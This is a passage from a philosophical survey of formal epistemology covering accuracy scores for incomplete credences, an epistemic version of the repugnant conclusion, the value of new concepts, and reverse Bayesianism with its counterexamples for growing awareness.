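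The fourth method penalizes the lack of an opinion by an amount between these extremes. Adopting a credence of 0.6 in B improves the score from 0.58 to 0.40 if B is true and worsens it to 0.80 if B is false. Someone with that credence expects a penalty of 0.48 for B and its negation together, slightly less than the 0.50 for having no opinion.

However, counting every missing credence as 0.5 is a mistake when a question has more than two answers. If a car is red, blue or green, credences of 0.5 in each colour are incoherent and score 0.75. Credences of 1/3 score better, at 0.67, whatever the colour is, so a person could always improve on having no opinion by dividing their credence evenly. Carr therefore suggests scoring a gap as the least opinionated coherent extension would score it. This extension keeps the person's existing credences and spreads the rest evenly over the possibilities they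 don't distinguish. Under a strictly proper score, a coherent person then expects to do worse by giving up an opinion, unless it was already as noncommittal as possible, in which case they expect no change.

This proposal requires a unique least opinionated extension, which may not exist because what counts as an even spread depends on how we divide the possibilities. Suppose the car is red and someone has credence 0.4 that it is. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", their inaccuracy score is 0.72, compared with 0.50 for having no opinion. If the possibilities are red, blue and green, their opinion extends to credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which score 0.54, compared with 0.67 for having no opinion. Forming the opinion made them less accurate on the first division and more accurate on the second. Carr accepts that the choice of possibilities may depend on the theorist's perspective.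 For a reasoner who keeps discovering new distinctions, a later discovery can therefore change whether an earlier opinion counts as an improvement.

We could assign a gap the whole range of scores that the person could have received by filling it, rather than a single number. In the example with A and B, the range for the person who thinks only about A is 0.08 to 2.08. The score for thinking about both is 0.40, which lies inside that range, so neither state counts as better. Carr shows that this happens whenever one state extends another, so this approach cannot explain why losing an opinion is ever irrational.

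### Which rivals count

If every added opinion is a gain, then any belief state with a gap is dominated by a larger one. Carr holds that this does not require everyone to have opinions about everything, because having dominated credences is irrational only if some undominated state is among the person's options. Carr discusses Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson, who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and cannot conceive of what it is like to see red. Larger states dominate hers, but she cannot adopt them until she sees something red, so on Carr's view she is no more irrational than someone who fails to acquire a billion dollars spontaneously.

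This defence covers only people who cannot entertain a proposition, not those who could but have not bothered to. Carr is willing to call ideal reasoners irrational for leaving such gaps. It would be harsh to say the same of anyone with limited time, since nearly everyone could form a few more opinions in the next minute.

Another problem arises if one more proposition can always be added. Every available belief state is then dominated by a larger available one, just as every choice is dominated in Pettigrew's game of naming numbers. Pettigrew's bridge premise rules out a credence function only if an undominated rival dominates it. If every rival is dominated, the premise rules out nothing, not even incoherent credences. The accuracy argument therefore needs some limit on which rivals count.

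Talbot writes in *Repugnant Accuracy* that Pettigrew's solution is to judge whether a belief state is rational by comparing it only with states that have the same agenda, even if we can compare the value of states with different agendas. Talbot is not sure this is right, but notes a precedent in ethics. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, can rank any two outcomes, but they judge a person's action only against outcomes the person could have brought about.

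The precedent fits Carr's restriction to available options better than it fits Pettigrew's restriction to the same agenda. People can often take up a new question or stop thinking about an old one, so belief states with other agendas are sometimes available to them.

Pettigrew's restriction saves the dominance theorem, but it lets people escape incoherence by dropping opinions. The person with incoherent credences about Eliot's novels could drop their opinion about "more than five". Their remaining credence of 0.95 is coherent, and nothing on the smaller agenda dominates it. They now pass the test without having learned anything new about Eliot. The same-agenda rule is thus a reasonable test of coherence at one time, but it must be combined with another principle, such as conceptual conservatism, to rule out dropping opinions just to become coherent.

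### The epistemic repugnant conclusion

The choice between totals and averages has a close parallel in population ethics, which Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, describe as the study of ethical issues that arise when actions can change who will come into existence. Total and average welfare rank outcomes identically when the number of people is fixed, but they can disagree when it varies. Derek Parfit observed that if total welfare is what matters, then for any population of very happy people, some much larger population in which everyone's life is barely worth living is better. He called this the repugnant conclusion.

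Talbot, developing a point of Carr's, describes an epistemic version of the repugnant conclusion, according to which, for any finite belief state that seems good, there is a better finite one in which every credence is only slightly more accurate than a neutral credence. Pettigrew imagines two people to illustrate the choice. Phoebe has very accurate credences in a million propositions. Daphne has credences in those and in 999 million others, but each of hers is only slightly more accurate than a neutral credence.

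Suppose we score each credence by subtracting its Brier penalty from 0.25, so that a credence of 0.5 scores zero. If Phoebe has credence 0.99 in each of a million truths, her total score is 249,900. If Daphne has credence 0.501 in each of a billion truths, each credence scores just under 0.001 and her total is 999,000. Daphne's total is nearly four times Phoebe's, although she is almost completely undecided about every proposition.

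Talbot chooses propositions that make the conclusion harder to accept. One person is almost certain of all the wisdom that humanity will ever acquire. Another leans only very slightly towards the truth about whether there is a particle at each of a vast number of arbitrary places and times. It seems plainly false that the second person's belief state is better, however many places and times are involved.

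Total inaccuracy and averaging both avoid the repugnant conclusion. But they also imply that knowing everything is no better than being certain of a single truth and having no other opinions, because both belief states get a perfect score.

Another idea from population ethics is to set a higher threshold, so that a credence adds value only if it is very accurate. Talbot uses 0.9. Under a Brier-based version of this rule, a credence of 0.89 in a truth has a value of 0.01 − 0.0121 = −0.0021, and certainty in a falsehood has a value of −0.99. Acquiring 472 credences of 0.89 in truths would then be worse than becoming certain of one falsehood.

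We could also let each credence count for less as the belief state grows, for example by dividing the total value by 100 plus the number of credences. A hundred credences worth 1 each would then score 100/200 = 0.50. Adding a hundred more worth 0.1 each would lower the score to 110/300 = 0.37, while adding a single bad credence worth −1 would lower it only to 99/201 = 0.49. So it can be better to add a bad credence than many good ones. Talbot argues, following a result that Gustaf Arrhenius proved about populations, that every version of this approach has the same defect.

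According to Talbot, Pettigrew argues that we should accept the repugnant conclusion, because the ways of avoiding it are just as implausible. Someone unsure which method is right might give each some weight. Greaves and Ord show that, in ethics, weighting theories by one's credence in them pushes one towards the total view, or a version of it with a threshold, as the number of lives at stake grows, even if one has little credence in either view. The same is likely to happen with beliefs, because totals keep growing as propositions are added, while averages stay within fixed limits.

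### Talbot's proof

Talbot's own solution is to argue that accuracy about boring topics, such as the number of dust motes on a desk, has either no value or infinitesimal value, meaning that no amount of it could equal the value of accuracy about an interesting topic. Daphne's billion opinions may therefore be worth less than Phoebe's million, if most of Daphne's are about trivia. It is quite plausible that some truths are not worth knowing, but the same solution would be unacceptable in ethics, where it would imply that some people's happiness adds nothing to the value of the world.

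The solution undermines the usual argument for coherence even if we compare only belief states with the same agenda. Let A be the proposition that there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. Let B be the proposition that there is intelligent life elsewhere or a particle at some arbitrary location. Credences of 0.7 in A and 0.4 in B are incoherent, because A implies B. Under the Brier score, credences of 0.55 in both dominate them:

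| What is true | Score of (0.7, 0.4) | Score of (0.55, 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| B only | 0.85 | 0.505 |
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.605 |

Now suppose that A is true and interesting, and B is boring. If accuracy about B has no value, only the penalties for A count, which are 0.09 for the incoherent person and 0.2025 for the coherent one. The incoherent credences are more valuable at that world, so the coherent ones no longer dominate them.

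Choosing a different coherent rival does not help. If the rival's credence in A is higher than 0.7, it does worse at a world where A is false and interesting and B is boring. If its credence in A is lower than 0.7, it does worse at a world where A is true and interesting and B is boring. If its credence in A is exactly 0.7, the two states differ only about B. They are then equally good if accuracy about B never has value. If accuracy about B has value at some world where B is true and at some world where B is false, the incoherent state does better at one of those worlds.

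A coherent rival could still do better if accuracy about B mattered only when B was true. Talbot excludes this case because raising a credence in B could then help but never hurt, so everyone would have to be certain of B whatever their evidence.

The argument doesn't depend on one of the two states being incoherent. For a pair of propositions like A and B, no assignment of credences dominates any other. Talbot expects such pairs to be common, because joining interesting propositions to boring ones with "or" or "and" produces them.

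It is hard to show that an incoherent person should expect to do better by becoming coherent, even though B might turn out to be interesting or useful. To calculate the expected benefit, we need credences about how likely that is. The person's actual credences may be wildly incoherent, so using them gives unreliable advice. If we instead use the credences they ought to have, we must explain why those should be coherent. Talbot argues that many propositions about the value of boring propositions are themselves boring, so the same problem arises again at each step of the explanation.

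A rule of treating every proposition as interesting cannot support a requirement of coherence for everyone, because whether the rule is good depends on the person and their surroundings. The argument for the rule is that people are bad at telling which propositions are interesting. Talbot replies with the example of a person who mistakes 99% of interesting propositions for boring ones, in surroundings where only one proposition in 10,000 is interesting. Almost everything this person judges boring really is boring, so they may do better by trusting their judgement.

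The proof depends on how much accuracy about boring propositions is worth and on whether that varies from world to world. Suppose accuracy about B is always worth a tenth as much as accuracy about A. The incoherent credences have weighted penalties of 0.126, 0.526 and 0.506 at the three worlds. Credences of 0.67 in both A and B do better at each world, with penalties of 0.120, 0.460 and 0.494. The dominance theorem still holds for any fixed, positive weights. But if every proposition has at least some minimum weight, the repugnant conclusion returns, because accuracy about enough trivial propositions will outweigh accuracy about any body of important ones.

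Weights with a finite total, like Walsh's, would limit the value of trivia without making it zero. But if the weights are assigned in the order that propositions arrive, all human wisdom is worth less to someone who learned a great deal of trivia first. Talbot rejects this consequence in a similar proposal.

In *Epistemic repugnance four ways*, Talbot (2021) extends the challenge beyond accuracy to all existing accounts of the value of beliefs, using four kinds of problem case that have no parallel in ethics. The challenge is already serious for the accuracy argument. Restricting comparisons to a single agenda settles which rivals count, but the argument also requires that every proposition on the agenda matters.

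### What a new concept is worth

A reasoner with an open agenda has some choice about which concepts to acquire. In the working draft *New Boundary Lines*, Pérez Carballo (2020) asks when it is rational to introduce a new concept. A person may think they are doing as well as they can with the options they have considered and still be glad to learn of another. Pérez Carballo imagines Tom, who has beliefs only about whether he is tired. Tom responds perfectly to his evidence on that question, but he would be better off asking other questions.

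In another of the draft's examples, a researcher studies creatures shaped like cubes and spheres, which produce offspring when squeezed together. In the first generation, a cube and a sphere always produce a cube. In the next, two cubes that each had a cube and a sphere as parents produce cubes only 75% of the time. The researcher then thinks of dividing cubes into "pure" and "hybrid". On the new hypothesis, two hybrids produce 25% pure cubes, 50% hybrids and 25% spheres, which accounts for the 75%.

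The researcher gets no special credit for this under any of Carr's scores. A credence about whether a cube is a hybrid counts as much as an equally accurate credence about anything else. Pérez Carballo proposes weighting accuracy about each proposition by that proposition's explanatory worth, a graded alternative to Talbot's division into interesting and boring. The dominance theorem still holds on a finite agenda if the weights are positive and are the same in every world, which rules out weights that depend on which explanation is true.

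In *Conceptual Evaluation*, Pérez Carballo starts from what concepts do for science, where the aims include accuracy, explanation and fruitfulness. The paper argues against setting the weights by how well concepts match the world's most natural properties. That approach would rank "green" above an artificial concept that groups green things with blue things. But if the natural properties are the basic ones on which all other facts depend, it would also make the concepts of fundamental physics automatically better than those of psychology.

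In *Having a Concept Has a Cost*, Deigan argues that even an ideal reasoner can lose something by having a concept they never misapply. The argument assumes that it is valuable to understand other people's thoughts from the inside. Children between about 6 and 12 often have a single concept that combines weight and density. They are puzzled when two blocks balance on a scale but only one sinks in water, because they want to say both that neither block is heavier and that the one that sank is heavier. Adults can explain this puzzlement but can't share it, because they know they can say that the block that sank is denser. According to Deigan, the child's way of thinking depends on lacking the adult's concepts, so acquiring them means losing the ability to understand the child's thoughts from the inside, although the benefits may be greater.

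Deigan's argument does not directly conflict with Carr's conservatism, which concerns only the ability to distinguish possibilities. An adult can draw every distinction a child can, and more, but loses a way of thinking about certain propositions. No score based only on credences and truth-values will reflect this loss.

Carr and Deigan both set aside the effort of storing and using more distinctions, which is the burden that matters most to a reasoner with limited computation. Each yes-or-no question that is independent of the earlier ones doubles the number of possibilities, so twenty such questions produce more than a million. Because of that effort, such a reasoner may have a good reason to leave a proposition off the agenda even when an accurate credence in it would be valuable.

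## Reverse Bayesianism and its counterexamples

When a new proposition joins the agenda, the credences already on it may have to change. Someone with credence 1/3 in each of "Jan is a liberal", "Jan is a centrist" and "Jan is a conservative" has nothing left for "Jan is a leftist". The best-known rule for making room is reverse Bayesianism. Let c be the person's credence function before their awareness grows and c′ their credence function afterwards. If they have learned nothing else in the meantime, then for old propositions X and Y,

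c(X)/c(Y) = c′(X)/c′(Y)

Defenders apply the rule only to certain pairs of propositions, and much of the dispute is about which pairs. The rule is simplest when X and Y are mutually exclusive possibilities, like the three about Jan. Their credences started out equal, so they have to stay equal. For example, the person could lower each to 0.3 and give 0.1 to "leftist".

The name refers to conditionalization, which also preserves the ratios between credences when evidence eliminates possibilities. If the person later learned that Jan is not a leftist, they would divide each 0.3 by 0.9 and return to 1/3.

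The rule doesn't determine how much credence the new possibility gets. Credences of 0.2 in each old possibility and 0.4 in "leftist" also obey it, as do credences of 0.01 and 0.97. If the new possibility gets credence k, the person multiplies each old credence by 1 − k, and k can be any number with 0 ≤ k < 1.

Reverse Bayesianism allows some drastic changes. In the earlier example, a person lowers their credence that Jan is a liberal from 0.9 on Monday to 0.1 on Tuesday after learning the word "leftist". Reverse Bayesianism allows this if the other old possibilities shrink in the same proportion, from a total of 0.1 to about 0.011, and "leftist" gets the remaining 0.889. It only forbids shifting credence from "liberal" to "centrist" or "conservative".

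### Deriving the rule from choices

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) named the rule and derived it from assumptions about choice. They start with the acts available to a person and their possible consequences. A state specifies the consequence of every act, so m acts and n consequences generate n^m states. Suppose a patient can take a tablet or have an injection, and each treatment would either cure them or fail. The table shows the four states and some credences the patient might have.

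| State | Tablet | Injection | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cures | cures | 0.3 |
| 2 | cures | fails | 0.3 |
| 3 | fails | cures | 0.2 |
| 4 | fails | fails | 0.2 |

An expansion occurs if the patient discovers a new consequence, for example that either treatment can cause a rash. Each treatment then has three possible consequences, so there are nine states: the original four and five in which at least one treatment causes a rash. One of Karni and Vierø's historical examples is syphilis, a consequence of sex that was new to Europeans after the voyages to the Americas.

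Discovering a new act instead refines the state space. If the patient hears of a medicated patch that would also either cure them or fail, the original four states become eight, because each divides into one where the patch works and one where it doesn't.

The patient might also discover a new link between a known act and a known consequence. Suppose they were certain that the injection works, and so had credence 0 in states 2 and 4, but then learned that it can fail. All four states were already on the agenda, so this is not awareness growth, but conditionalization can't model it either, because it never raises a credence from 0. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, unaware that the mosquitoes breeding in the water carried yellow fever.

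The person is assumed to maximize expected utility when choosing among bets at every stage. The result about new consequences depends on an axiom called awareness consistency. If two bets have the same payoff as each other in every new state, the person must rank them the same way they earlier ranked the corresponding bets on the old states.

Before hearing about the rash, the patient is indifferent between a bet on state 1 with a prize worth 2 units of utility and a bet on state 4 with a prize worth 3, because 0.3 × 2 = 0.2 × 3. If neither bet pays anything in the new states, the patient must still be indifferent, so 2c′(state 1) = 3c′(state 4) and the ratio between the two credences is still 3 to 2. A further axiom, invariant risk preferences, prevents the relative values of the prizes from changing. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) cites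 a proof that the other axioms imply this one.

Similar axioms cover new acts and new links. When the patch divides state 1 in two, the credences in the two parts still sum to 0.3, but the rule doesn't specify how the patient should divide that credence between them. When the injection turns out to be fallible, some credence moves from states 1 and 3 to states 2 and 4, and the ratio between states 1 and 3 stays the same.

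The rule doesn't depend on expected utility theory. In *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) derive it from weaker axioms about choice. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) develop a generalization in which discovering a new consequence can rule out some of the old states.

These derivations show what the rule implies for choices, but they give little independent reason to accept it. Suppose hearing about the rash makes the patient suspect that both treatments are more powerful than they had seemed. The patient will now prefer the bet on state 1 to the bet on state 4, which violates awareness consistency. Anyone who thinks this change of mind is reasonable will reject the axiom for the same reason they reject the rule.

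### Narrowing the newcomer's share

Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of the new events. Chakravarty and colleagues show how much the extra assumption of act independence can add. Under this assumption, the consequence of one act is probabilistically independent of the consequences of the others.

Suppose the patient learns that the tablet causes a rash with probability 0.1 and the injection with probability 0.2. The probability that neither would cause one is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the patient multiplies each of the four old credences by 0.72. Independence also determines the credences in the five new states:

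| | Injection cures | Injection fails | Injection causes a rash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet cures | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.108 |
| Tablet fails | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.072 |
| Tablet causes a rash | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Reverse Bayesianism alone would require only that the four credences in the top left stay in the ratio 3:3:2:2.

Act independence is plausible for some acts but not for others. Chakravarty and colleagues suggest that whether fracking contaminates groundwater is probably independent of whether importing liquefied gas causes an explosion. But whether someone would contract HIV from sharing needles is related to whether they would contract it from unprotected sex, because both depend on how common HIV is. The outcomes in the medical example could also be related, since a patient with sensitive skin might get a rash from both treatments.

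If the acts are not independent, the person also needs to know how they are correlated. For a new act that has some consequence with probability δ, the credence in an old state s together with that consequence is

δc(s) + ρ√(δ(1 − δ)c(s)(1 − c(s)))

where ρ is the correlation between s and the new act's having that consequence. If the patch works with probability 0.5, independence implies that half of state 1's credence, 0.15, goes to the part where the patch works. With a correlation of 0.2, that part gets about 0.196. A new consequence that several acts share requires more information still, because the person needs the probability that those acts would all have it.

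Even with independence, the person needs a source for the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the person learns them in making the discovery. In their application to accident law, a court provides the information when it announces a new standard of care, but someone who has merely thought of a new possibility has no such source.

### Awareness growth that comes with evidence

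Philosophers usually state the rule for propositions rather than acts. Richard Bradley defends a version in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) that Pettigrew calls Rigid Extension. It says that new credences, conditional on the old possibilities, must equal the old credences:

c′(X | one of the old possibilities is true) = c(X)

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, illustrates Bradley's view with a weather forecast. If someone has credence 0.2 that tomorrow will be cold and cloudy, and then begins to think about humidity, they should keep that credence and divide it between humid and non-humid weather. If someone has credence 0.4 in cold and rainy weather and 0.1 in cold and snowy weather, and then realizes that it might be misty instead, they can lower both credences but must keep the first four times as large as the second.

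The conditional form avoids a problem with negations. If the ratio rule applied to "liberal" and "not liberal", with credences of 1/3 and 2/3, both credences would have to stay the same, since they must still sum to 1. The same reasoning would fix the credences in "centrist" and "conservative", leaving no credence for "leftist". Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* therefore restricts the ratio rule to incompatible basic propositions, which contain no logical connectives such as "not" or "or". Bradley's version needs no such restriction here, because if "leftist" is false, "not liberal" means "centrist or conservative".

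People often acquire new concepts and new evidence at the same time. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, covers these cases with a rule called extended Bayesianism. A person first extends their credences to the new propositions, leaving their old credences unchanged, and then conditionalizes on the evidence. They need not take these steps consciously, as long as the steps could have produced their new credences.

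In Piermont's example, a patient has credence 1/2 in disease A, 1/4 in B and 1/4 in C. The doctor explains that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that the tests rule out C2. If the patient splits the credence in C equally between the variants, each gets 1/8. Removing C2 leaves a total of 7/8, and renormalizing gives credences of 4/7 in A, 2/7 in B and 1/7 in C1. A is still twice as probable as B, but C has gone from being as probable as B to half as probable as B, because the evidence ruled out one of its variants.

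In general, if the evidence is compatible with every part of two old propositions, the ratio of their probabilities can't change. If the evidence rules out part of one, the ratio can change only in favour of the other.

These constraints almost disappear when the evidence cuts across all the old possibilities. Suppose the doctor instead reports that the patient has a genetic marker, new to the patient, that some but not all people with each disease have. The patient's old credences don't determine how the marker relates to the diseases. The patient may suppose that nearly everyone with A has it and hardly anyone with B or C does, or the reverse, so their new credence in A could be close to 1 or close to 0. The only requirement is that old credences of 0 stay at 0. Piermont regards this freedom as an advantage, since the rule constrains how people interpret evidence only where the evidence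 bears on what they already had in mind. It also means that the rule gives less guidance the more revolutionary a discovery is.

### The singer in the shower

Mahtani's main counterexample involves no new evidence. A guest is staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. The guest hears singing from the shower and thinks it must be either the landlord or Bob, with credence 0.5 in each. Since Bob is a tenant and the landlord isn't, the guest also has credence 0.5 that a tenant is singing. The guest then realizes that there might be another tenant.

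The guest had equal credence in "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing", so the ratio rule requires the two credences to stay equal. But the credence that a tenant is singing must now be the sum of the credence that Bob is singing and the credence that the other tenant is singing. The guest must therefore give the new possibility credence 0, which means being certain that the other tenant is not singing.

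Restricting the rule to basic propositions doesn't help, because none of these propositions contains a logical connective. Restricting it to mutually exclusive propositions doesn't help either. "The landlord is singing" and "a tenant is singing" exclude each other and cover every case, so they both stay at 0.5. "The landlord is singing" and "Bob is singing" also exclude each other, so "Bob is singing" stays at 0.5 too, which again leaves a probability of 0 for the other tenant.

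A more promising restriction, which Mahtani takes from Steele and Stefánsson, limits the rule to pairs for which the awareness growth is evidentially irrelevant. A pair qualifies if the new proposition excludes both members, or if their ratio conditional on the new proposition equals their old ratio. "Another tenant is singing" excludes both the landlord and Bob, so those two credences stay equal. It excludes Bob but not "a tenant is singing", so the ratio between Bob and "a tenant is singing" can change. The guest could have credence 0.4 in the landlord, 0.4 in Bob and 0.2 in the other tenant, so the credence that a tenant is singing rises to 0.6. This seems right, since there may now be two tenants who could be in the shower.

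Mahtani shows that the same restriction fails in another case. Someone about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so they have credence 0.5 in each of heads, tails and the lion landing face up. They then realize that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead. Stonehenge landing face up is incompatible with both heads and the lion, so the restricted rule keeps those two credences equal. If their credence in Stonehenge is 0.2, their credences in heads and the lion fall to 0.4 each, and their credence in tails rises to 0.6. But learning that the tails side might show a different picture is no reason to think it more likely to land face up. The person should keep heads and tails at 0.5 and take the credence for Stonehenge entirely from the lion.

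The two cases have the same logical structure and start with the same credences. In the flat, the person should preserve the ratio between the landlord and Bob, the narrower of the two descriptions, but with the coin they should preserve the ratio between heads and tails, the wider one. A rule that depends only on the old credences and the logical relations between propositions can't require both.

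Mahtani attributes the difference to attitudes the person already had towards the possibilities they weren't consciously considering. Suppose the singer calls out and turns out to be another tenant. A guest on a first visit to what looks like shared accommodation will be mildly surprised, while a close friend who has often stayed in the flat and never heard of another tenant will be astonished. Their different reactions are hard to explain if neither had any prior attitude to the possibility. And if they had unconscious credences in it all along, they can respond to whatever prompted the thought by ordinary conditionalization.

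This explains momentary oversights well, but it covers only some cases of awareness growth. Mahtani sets aside radically new concepts and childhood learning. A nineteenth-century physicist, for example, plausibly had no attitude, conscious or unconscious, to special relativity.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to the same cases by dividing awareness growth into two stages. In the first, awareness revision, the person works out which propositions they can now distinguish and which of these are the same as their old ones. In the second, belief extension, they assign credences. Reverse Bayesianism belongs to the second stage, and Roussos reformulates it to use the results of the first, which lets it handle cases like Mahtani's.

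The flat and coin examples suggest how this could work. At first, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" describe a single possibility. Once the guest distinguishes them, the guest has to decide which one corresponds to the old possibility. If it is "Bob is singing", the guest preserves the ratio between the probabilities that the landlord is singing and that Bob is. In the coin case, the old possibility corresponds to "tails", so the person preserves the ratio between the probabilities of heads and tails.

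The rule now gives sensible answers, but they depend largely on how people first match old propositions with new ones, which Roussos's model leaves open. He recommends matching them conservatively, by keeping any earlier reasoning about the structure of the possibilities unless the new idea affects it. He works this out only for a special case and describes the proposal as partial.

### Splitting "liberal"

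Pettigrew's counterexample is harder to avoid by matching propositions more carefully, because it is clear which old proposition is which. It concerns a version of the rule closer to Karni and Vierø's, which applies only to the most specific propositions on the old agenda, meaning mutually exclusive propositions with no stronger proposition on the agenda.

Suppose someone has credence 1/3 in each of "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative", the most specific propositions they have about Jan's politics. They then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals, who want the state to keep markets competitive, and classical liberals. The rule requires the three original credences to stay equal. But the person might reason that they chose 1/3 only because they had no information about how common each position was. They still have no such information, and there are now four positions, so they give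 each 1/4, as they would have if they had known about all four from the beginning. Their credence that Jan is a liberal is now 1/2, twice their credence that Jan is a conservative.

One could object that ordoliberals and classical liberals are subcategories and should not count equally with centrists and conservatives. Pettigrew replies that a label's place in the hierarchy is not a reliable guide to how many people it fits, because getting one's position recognized as a main category can be a political achievement.

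A stronger objection is that counting categories makes credences unstable. If the person next learned of five kinds of conservative, each of the eight positions would get credence 1/8. The credence that Jan is a liberal would fall from 1/2 to 1/4, and the credence that she is a conservative would rise from 1/4 to 5/8. It is odd for the person's opinions about Jan to change this much just because their vocabulary has grown.

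However, reverse Bayesianism preserves whatever influence the first set of categories had on a person's credences. Someone who knew all four positions from the start, two of them liberal, could reasonably have credence 1/4 in each, and so 1/2 in "liberal". Someone who started with three and followed the rule would keep credence 1/3 in "liberal". They now have the same concepts and neither has any evidence, so they disagree only because one of them learned a word later.

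The counterexample is strongest when the old credences came from dividing evenly among the known options. If the 1/3s came from a large survey of people like Jan, learning that liberals come in two kinds would be no reason to change them. Similarly, in the coin case, discovering Stonehenge doesn't justify giving 1/3 each to heads, lion and Stonehenge.

Karni and Vierø's original framework partly avoids the problem. A new act divides every conceivable state into the same number of parts, one for each consequence, so someone who considers all the states possible and divides their credence evenly among them preserves the old ratios. The conflict arises when a discovery splits some possibilities into more parts than others, as it does for Jan.

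### When a new idea bears on an old question

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism fails whenever the new proposition is evidence for one old proposition over another. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner entering their best friend's house on an evening when the partner had claimed to be working late, and becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend then points out that the two might be planning a surprise party, which had not occurred to this person. This lowers the person's confidence that the two are having an affair relative to their confidence that the two are just warm friends.

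A refinement can have the same effect. Someone is deciding whether to see a film and knows only that it is a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. They then realize that its language could be easy or difficult. They know the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so they expect easy language, which they associate with thrillers. Suppose they started with credence 0.5 in each genre. If their credence in easy language is 0.8, and their credence in a thriller is 0.6 given easy language and 0.3 given difficult language, then their new credence in a thriller is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. The ratio of their credence in a thriller to their credence in a comedy has risen from 1 to about 1.17.

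Steele and Stefánsson's other example is special relativity, which changed physicists' relative confidence in hypotheses about the speed of light. This example shows the effect of new awareness less clearly, because they include the physicists' later acceptance of the theory, which depended on more than becoming aware of it.

A defender of reverse Bayesianism could say that the person choosing a film reasoned badly at the start, since they already knew what the owner was like and should have expected a thriller. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the person couldn't have drawn this conclusion without the idea that films differ in how difficult their language is.

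Another defence is that the old and new propositions are different even if the same words express them. "They are having an affair" would mean one thing before the person thinks of the surprise party and another afterwards, so the ratio of credences between the same two propositions would not have changed. This saves the rule, but if awareness growth replaces every proposition, then no proposition has both an old and a new credence, and the rule constrains nothing.

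One could also divide each example into two steps. First the person's awareness grows and their credences keep the old ratios, and then they learn something that changes those ratios. Steele and Stefánsson object that the person receives no further evidence to justify the second step, so their credences would have to change spontaneously. Mahtani adds that in the singer case, if the first step gives the other tenant credence 0, conditionalization cannot raise it in the second.

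Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, concedes that the rule has exceptions and doesn't expect to find a rule without them. He argues that it can still be part of a general procedure for revising credences, because it identifies the smallest change that awareness growth requires. A person could start from that change and depart from it when the new proposition bears on the old ones. This is reasonable advice, but the counterexamples don't show how far to depart.

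Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker principle, awareness rigidity, which is close to Bradley's condition. It requires a person's old credences to equal their new credences conditional on the new proposition that best corresponds to everything they used to consider possible. If drama is the new genre, that proposition is "thriller or comedy". For refinements, the corresponding proposition includes every new possibility, so awareness rigidity implies that no old credence can change. The film example is therefore also a counterexample to this principle. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether it holds for expansions.

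Their explanation is that awareness growth replaces the person's whole set of possibilities. In their model, a possibility assigns "true" or "false" to every basic proposition on the agenda. Adding a basic proposition produces new possibilities, each of which also assigns a truth value to the added proposition. "Thriller" now corresponds to a different set of possibilities, so there is no clear boundary between the credences that the discovery affects and those it leaves alone. They conclude that there is no general notion of conservative change for growing awareness.

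That conclusion doesn't follow from the model alone. The possibilities also change when a person thinks of a new genre that has nothing to do with whether the film is in French or German, yet it seems right to preserve the ratio between their credences in the two languages. Steele and Stefánsson accept this and suggest that ratios stay the same when the new propositions are evidentially irrelevant to the old pair. The coin case shows that this suggestion needs more than the formal definition of irrelevance that Mahtani examines. The person has to judge whether the discovery matters to the comparison, and their old credences may not contain that judgement.

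### Doubts about the old credences

The rule also assumes that the old credences should be kept. Someone who discovers a serious gap in their thinking might reasonably reconsider those credences too. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, represents this doubt with second-order credences, which are credences about which first-order credence function to use. The person adopts the function with the highest second-order credence. When their awareness grows, they extend every candidate function by reverse Bayesianism, distribute each candidate's second-order credence among its extensions, and again adopt the highest-ranked function.

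Suppose someone has second-order credence 0.9 in a function that gives a proposition p credence 1/2, and 0.1 in a function that gives p credence 2/3. They adopt the first. They then become aware of another proposition, q. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how p and q are related, so the first function might have ten extensions, all of which still give p credence 1/2. If these extensions share the 0.9 equally, each gets 0.09. If the second function has only one extension, that extension keeps the whole 0.1 and now has the highest second-order credence, so the person switches to it. Their credence in p moves from 1/2 to 2/3, which violates the ratio rule, even though they applied the rule to every candidate and to their second-order credences.

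The same thing can happen however small the initial doubt is, if the favoured function has enough extensions. Schipper describes the result both as a possible criticism of reverse Bayesianism and as a generalization that allows a person to abandon their old credences after a transformative idea.

The reversal depends on adopting a single function. If the person averaged the candidates instead, their credence in p would be 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.517, both before and after. In the example, the favoured function loses its top rank because its support is spread over more extensions, not because q gives reason to doubt it. Schipper acknowledges that choosing the top-ranked function is not entirely Bayesian. He still expects reverse Bayesianism to be useful in economics, because knowing how likelihood ratios carry over helps researchers work out how the optimal menu of contracts changes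 with awareness.

People can plan for discoveries without knowing how those discoveries will change their credences. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to people who expect to find consequences they can't yet describe. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson accept that awareness growth can change a person's beliefs radically and unpredictably, but argue that anticipating it has quite predictable effects. On their view, a rational person may respond to an unexpected idea in almost any way, but is much more limited in how they can expect themselves to respond.

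## Accuracy arguments for updating, applied to awareness growth

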